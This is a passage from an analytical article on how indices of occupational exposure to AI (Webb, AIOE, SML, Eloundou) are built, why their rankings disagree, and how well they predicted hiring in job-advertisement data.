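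The projection assumes that the historical pattern of long-run substitution will continue, an assumption the exposure scores cannot test. In the May 2019 draft, Webb warned against reading the scores as forecasts of automation or job losses. He gave the example of astronomers, who score high even though AI seems more likely to be a tool for them than a replacement. The later version added the historical test, but that test concerned technologies aimed mostly at lower-paid and middle-paid work, so it does not settle whether high-paid analysts will fare as welders and clerks did.

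Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about pay. They project that AI will shift demand towards occupations with lower wages and less education, which would reverse the trend of the twentieth century. But this result also depends on an assumption, that AI will automate cognitive tasks that require little experience, so it does not independently confirm Webb's forecast. They also expect AI to favor occupations with more men, whereas Webb's draft found men to be more exposed.

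### What patent titles leave out

A patent shows that someone sought legal protection for an invention. Some companies file patents to block competitors and never build the product, while others keep working systems secret. Patenting is also more common in some sectors than in others, which may move industrial and medical work up the ranking. Webb described the scores as a leading indicator of technological change rather than a measure of adoption.

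The method also captures only direct effects on existing tasks. A technology can reduce demand for a job without performing the same tasks. For example, ticket barriers can replace a railway's ticket inspectors, and cars reduced the demand for horse breeders, but the wording of the patents would not resemble that of the jobs. The method also misses new tasks that a technology creates.

Patent titles contain little information. The 16,485 AI patents in the May draft produced 8,264 verb-noun pairs, or about one for every two patents. "Methods and apparatus for reinforcement learning" produced none. A title that mentioned a "voice recognition method" also produced none, because it expressed the action as a noun. To save computing time, Webb also kept only the most frequent pairs, which make up 80 percent of all occurrences, so rarer pairs score zero.

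Webb's search terms determine which patents count as AI, and they do not include "machine learning". That is the most common keyword in the 24,758 AI patents behind the AII measure, appearing in 10,904 of them, although some of those patents presumably also contain one of Webb's terms. A different list of terms could therefore select a substantially different set of inventions.

### From word pairs to text embeddings

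Later researchers addressed the problem of wording with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning, so passages with similar meanings have similar lists even if they share few words. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* used embeddings to compare 17,879 O\*NET tasks with the titles and abstracts of US patents granted from 2015 to 2022. The researchers matched each task to its most similar patent and counted the task as affected if that similarity was in the top tenth of all tasks. An occupation's AII score is the share of its tasks that are affected. Cardiovascular technologists have the highest score, with 16 of 25 tasks affected.

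Part of the ranking changed. Medical technicians and power dispatchers are still near the top, and many managers and kitchen workers are still near the bottom. But insurance underwriters are the fifth least affected occupation, even though Webb's draft placed credit and fraud analysts, who also assess financial risk, among the most exposed. Proofreaders are among the 20 least affected, as are paralegals and telemarketers in a version that uses patents from 2010 to 2022. The low scores for proofreaders and paralegals are hard to accept because so much of their work is with text. The patents end too early to reflect the spread of large language models.

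Embeddings also introduce mistakes. AII matches a substance abuse counselor's task of developing treatment plans with a patent for planning radiotherapy, because both passages concern treatment plans. The article presents this as an advantage of using abstracts, since one patent can apply to several sectors, but software that calculates radiation doses is of no obvious use to the counselor. Two of the researchers judged 100 matches by hand and agreed almost perfectly, which shows that their judgments were consistent but not that the matches were right.

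The article's main example of a false match by Webb is also mistaken. Webb scores elevator installers as highly exposed to robots, but the article says Webb wrongly rated them as highly exposed to AI. Its finding that only 1 of their 20 tasks closely matches an AI patent therefore concerns a different technology from Webb's score.

Whether most jobs or only some count as exposed also depends partly on the cutoff. As with the percentiles used for SML, a tenth of all tasks count as affected by definition. If the researchers had used the top twentieth, 55 percent of occupations would have had no affected tasks. RAND's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Force* (2023), which also compared the text of patents and job tasks, found nearly all US occupations exposed to AI patents.

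Liu and colleagues used embeddings to extend the method back to 1850. No official task descriptions exist for most of that period, so they had a language model with web search list the tasks of each census occupation in each decade. The generated tasks resembled official descriptions where these existed. A task's exposure is the share of a period's patents that closely match it.

Liu and colleagues' most useful addition is a measure of how unevenly exposure is spread across each occupation's tasks, calculated as the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that two jobs have four tasks each. In one job every task has an exposure of 0.2, and in the other a single task has 0.8 and the rest have 0. Both average 0.2, so an average like Webb's would not separate them, but the new measure is 0 for the first job and 0.12 for the second. Workers in the second job can hand over one task and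 spend more time on the others. In the historical data, for a given average exposure, a one standard deviation increase in this concentration was associated with employment growth 6 to 7 percentage points higher over a decade. This offsets about half the loss associated with a similar increase in average exposure, and supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues' argument that the mix of tasks within a job matters as much as its overall score.

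## Why the three rankings disagree, and how they fared against hiring data

An occupation's exposure score depends heavily on which index a researcher uses. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.03 between AIOE and the Webb score across 773 occupations. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) puts the same correlation at 0.31. The results may differ because Webb's scores and AIOE use different occupation codes, and the two researchers may have matched them differently. Even at 0.31, one score would account for less than 10 percent of the variation in the other.

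The research institute Epoch AI compared SML with an early version of the Felten index and found that each accounts for 8 percent of the variation in the other, a correlation of about 0.28. That was the closest agreement Epoch AI found between any two AI indices. The Webb score had no correlation with either SML or the Felten index.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* where the indices disagree. For the Felten measure, they used AI Occupational Impact, the 2019 forerunner of AIOE. This measure is high for managers, professionals and office staff, and low for service, production and construction workers. The Webb score rises strongly with wages but is low in office and sales work. SML is high in office and sales work and low for professionals, with no systematic relation to wages.

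The published lists of the most and least exposed occupations show specific disagreements. College history teachers rank 16th of 774 occupations on AIOE, but Webb places college instructors near the bottom. Credit authorizers rank fourth on SML and 15th on AIOE, but they do the kind of office work that tends to score low on Webb's index. Concierges rank first on SML and power plant operators rank near the top of Webb's index, but neither occupation is among the 20 with the highest AIOE. The rankings agree more at the bottom. Plasterers are fifth from last on SML and 18th from last on AIOE. Dancers have the lowest AIOE, and Webb lists performers among the least exposed.

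Epoch AI also checked the indices against case studies of AI in customer support, translation, software engineering and management consulting. AIOE scores are high for all these jobs. Webb scores are high for programmers and management analysts but middling for customer service, and SML scores are generally lower. This evidence favors AIOE, but it covers only a handful of jobs, most of them chosen by researchers who wanted to study language models.

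### Where the differences come from

The indices differ first in the unit they score. AIOE scores abilities, so two jobs that need the same abilities get the same score, however different their tasks. A college teacher needs to understand speech, express ideas and reason, all of which score high. Webb instead looked for patents on the tasks teachers do, and found few. SML scores work activities, which fall between abilities and tasks.

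The second difference is the evidence of what AI can do, which matters much more for Webb's index than for AIOE. The language-modeling version of AIOE ranks occupations in nearly the same order as the original, so an occupation's score depends largely on its mix of abilities, whichever AI applications the index includes. With Webb's method, by contrast, AI patents and robot patents give high scores to jobs at opposite ends of the wage distribution. The patents also help explain why Webb's scores are relatively high in farming and mining, since many patents before generative AI covered industrial uses such as sorting agricultural products.

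Acemoglu and colleagues add that the Felten measure and the Webb score reflect what AI could already do, while SML also covers tasks that machine learning might perform in the near future. This difference in timing could explain why SML predicted hiring in the 2010s less well. It is a weaker explanation for why the rankings disagree, because Felten and colleagues also call their 2021 index forward-looking, yet it ranks much the same jobs highly as its predecessors did.

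Much of the disagreement over office and sales jobs comes from how the indices treat ordinary software. Webb built a separate software index, on which these jobs score high, so work that conventional programs can do does not raise their AI score. SML does not separate the two, and its statements about rules and routine raise the scores of such work. Some of the online services that Brynjolfsson cited to defend the concierges' high score would count as software in Webb's scheme.

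Finally, random error in the ratings pulls correlations towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

If SML had a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variation in its scores was random error, and the Felten measure had no error, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.28, the figure implied by Epoch AI's comparison. That much error is conceivable for SML because its occupation scores are close together. But it cannot explain the low correlation between AIOE and Webb. If half the variation in Webb's scores were error, correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.03 to 0.04.

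### How much of AIOE is specific to AI

Rai tested whether AIOE measures exposure to AI or simply how cognitive a job is. Rai first ran a principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of scores that captures the most variation. For the AI applications behind AIOE, that combination captured about 88 percent of the variation, so scoring occupations on image recognition, translation or chess gives much the same ranking.

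Rai then compared three exposure scores with indices of how much cognitive and manual work each job involves. The third score, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, uses GPT-4's ratings of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes.

| Correlation with | AIOE | Eloundou (GPT-4) | Webb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Manual ability | −0.91 | −0.83 | not given |
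| AIOE | 1 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

AIOE had a correlation of only −0.33 with routine task intensity, an older measure of how routine a job is. It therefore overlaps specifically with cognitive work, not with the routine work that earlier computers took over.

The overlap affects results about pay. Occupations with higher AIOE tend to have higher wages, but after Rai adjusted for cognitive content, higher AIOE was associated with lower wages. Adjusting for routineness barely changed the original relationship. The wages of exposed and less exposed occupations had also seemed to diverge before ChatGPT appeared, but this divergence shrank almost to zero when Rai adjusted for cognitive content. The modest associations between Webb's index and wages did not reverse.

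Cognitive abilities are AIOE's main driver, which partly explains its strong correlation with a cognitive index. The correlation does not prove AIOE wrong, because a good exposure index should be high for cognitive jobs if AI mostly affects cognitive work. But when high-AIOE jobs change, researchers cannot easily tell whether the cause was AI or something else that affected desk work, such as a shift to working from home. Adjusting for cognitive content helps only to a point, because little of AIOE's variation remains afterwards.

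Rai's paper is a single-author working paper, and it does not test whether Webb's score is valid. A low correlation with cognitive content shows only that the score is not a proxy for cognitive content, and a list of random numbers would also have a low correlation.

### The test on job advertisements

Acemoglu and colleagues compared the indices using US online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018, supplied by Burning Glass Technologies, which collected postings from about 40,000 job boards and company websites. They treated all of a firm's postings in one local labor market as an establishment. For each establishment, they averaged the exposure scores of the occupations it advertised in 2010–12, then measured how its hiring had changed by 2016–18.

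If AI can do part of an establishment's work, the establishment should start recruiting people who can build or run AI systems. Acemoglu and colleagues counted a posting as an AI vacancy if it asked for a skill such as machine learning, computer vision or speech recognition. Their sample covered more than a million establishments and excluded the information sector and professional and business services, whose firms often sell AI to others.

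The table shows the approximate percentage change in vacancies associated with one standard deviation more exposure. On the Felten measure, one standard deviation is about the difference between finance and mining. An asterisk marks estimates smaller than twice their standard error, which are hard to distinguish from zero.

| Vacancies and index | No controls | Industry | Firm | Industry and job mix | Firm and job mix |
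|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: Felten | 16.0 | 9.2 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| AI: Webb | 6.6 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 0.4\* | 1.1\* |
| AI: SML | 3.8 | −2.2 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Non-AI: Felten | −13.8 | −11.9 | −4.8 | −12.4 | −4.0 |
| Non-AI: Webb | −17.2 | −6.7 | −2.2 | −8.3 | 1.5\* |
| Non-AI: SML | 7.0 | 2.1\* | 1.0\* | 2.2\* | −3.0 |

The "industry" columns compare establishments in the same industry and also adjust for firm size. The "firm" columns compare establishments of the same firm. All four adjust for location, and "job mix" means the share of postings in sales and administration. (The notes under the article's tables swap Webb and SML, but the panel headings and the main text have them the right way round.)

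Only the Felten measure has consistent results in every column. Establishments more exposed by that measure advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs. Adding Webb's software score as a control hardly changed the result for AI jobs, from 16.9 to 17.5 in the last column, so the Felten measure was not simply measuring exposure to ordinary software.

Webb's score stops predicting AI hiring once the comparison adjusts for sales and administrative jobs. Much of its predictive power may therefore come from its low scores for those jobs, which were less common at establishments that took up AI. SML, by contrast, gives those jobs high scores, which makes its relation to AI hiring negative in two columns. Adjusting for the jobs makes the relation positive again, and in the last two columns SML predicts AI vacancies better than Webb's score does. Acemoglu and colleagues put more weight on Webb's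 score than on SML, a choice that the non-AI results seem to support better than the AI results do.

None of the indices predicts an individual establishment's AI vacancy growth well. The Felten measure accounts for about 2.6 percent of the variation and Webb's score for about 0.7 percent. Even an establishment's full mix of detailed occupations accounts for only about 10 percent.

The timing supports an AI explanation for the Felten result. AI vacancies began rising rapidly around 2015. The Felten measure had no clear relation to non-AI hiring in 2010–14, but in 2014–18 one standard deviation more exposure went with a fall of about 12 percent. This also answers part of Rai's objection, because a general decline in cognitive work could explain the result only if it began around the same time. Webb's score, without controls, already went with a fall of 7.5 percent in 2010–14, so something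 other than AI may have contributed.

In postings for non-AI jobs, establishments with greater exposure on any of the three indices also dropped more old skills and added more new ones. Within firms, only the disappearance of old skills remained clearly related to exposure. SML therefore provides some information about how work changed, even though its results for hiring are unstable.

### From establishments to the whole economy

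Fewer job postings don't necessarily mean lower employment, so Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the change in employment from the postings by assuming that workers leave at a fixed rate. On the Felten measure, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 7.2 percent lower non-AI employment by 2018, but the standard error was 4.7, so the estimate is compatible with no effect.

Establishments that advertised more AI jobs also tended to increase their other hiring. Acemoglu and colleagues reconcile this with the negative relationship between AI exposure and hiring by noting that growing firms may adopt AI for reasons unrelated to their existing tasks. They roughly estimate that the AI adoption that did stem from those tasks reduced non-AI hiring by about 1 percent in finance and slightly less in manufacturing.

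Effects this small would be hard to see in national statistics, and the researchers report no relation between exposure and employment or wages across whole industries or occupations. But in their table, wages in occupations one standard deviation more exposed on the Felten measure grew 0.17 percentage points a year more slowly in 2010–18 (standard error 0.06). This could be chance, since the table contains 27 estimates and neither of the other indices shows the same result.

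### Different aspects of AI, or different things

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that each index captures a different aspect of AI exposure. They find it reassuring that the Felten measure and Webb's score give broadly similar results despite ranking jobs so differently. On this view, an office might be exposed to language software and a power plant to fault detection, and no single ranking would be right for both.

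Epoch AI leaves open the less favorable possibility that some indices are simply less accurate. The hiring data partly support this. Webb's score is no longer related to AI vacancies after one reasonable adjustment, and the relation for SML changes sign twice. The main regressions also include only one AI index at a time. Including two together would show whether each adds information the other lacks, as the more favorable reading implies.

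Measuring AI adoption by AI vacancies may put SML at a disadvantage. A call center that buys a finished chatbot does not need to hire a machine learning specialist, so its use of AI would not show up in vacancies. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that outsourcing could lead them to understate AI activity. If employers of sales and office workers are more likely to buy AI than build it, the test would miss some of the exposure that SML predicts.

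### Comparisons since 2025

Later employment data have not settled which index is best. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that between 2022 and early 2025 unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers with the highest AIOE and by 0.94 points among the fifth with the lowest. Results with Webb's score were broadly similar. With two scores made with language models, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else, by about 0.2 and 0.3 points. Exposed workers have more education on average, which could hide an effect of AI or produce a false one.

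In 2026 the labor economist Levanon compared AIOE and the Eloundou score with changes in employment. One had a correlation of 0.28 with job growth and the other 0.05. A ranking of near-term job losses should have had a clearly negative correlation. Clerical and sales employment had fallen sharply, while much professional and managerial work had grown. SML might fit this pattern better because it is high for clerical and sales jobs, but those jobs were already declining for other reasons before the AI boom.

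Schaal had three language models rate about 19,000 tasks on features such as how much training data exists for them. The resulting index correlates at 0.72 with the Eloundou score, but Schaal reports a negative relation to AIOE and SML and concludes that the older indices are hardly related to the newer ones. For AIOE, that conclusion is hard to reconcile with Rai's correlation of 0.86 between AIOE and the Eloundou score. If both correlations held for the same occupations, Schaal's index and AIOE would have to correlate at 0.27 or higher. The negative sign in Schaal's regression probably arises because the regression also includes the Eloundou score, so the coefficient on AIOE reflects only the variation that AIOE does not share with that score.

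Using language models as raters has not eliminated rating noise. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, found that changing a model's randomness setting altered its label for more than 20 percent of tasks. Giving the models news reports and research abstracts to consult cut that share to under 1.6 percent. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same rubric and tasks, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. In their county-level analysis, changing the model turned a significant negative estimate into an insignificant positive one.

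Better raters would still leave some choices open. In a second paper, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) show that their count of exposed workers can be higher or lower than the Eloundou score's, depending on how much credit they give to tasks that AI could speed up only with software nobody has built yet. They argue that no data can determine the right amount of credit.
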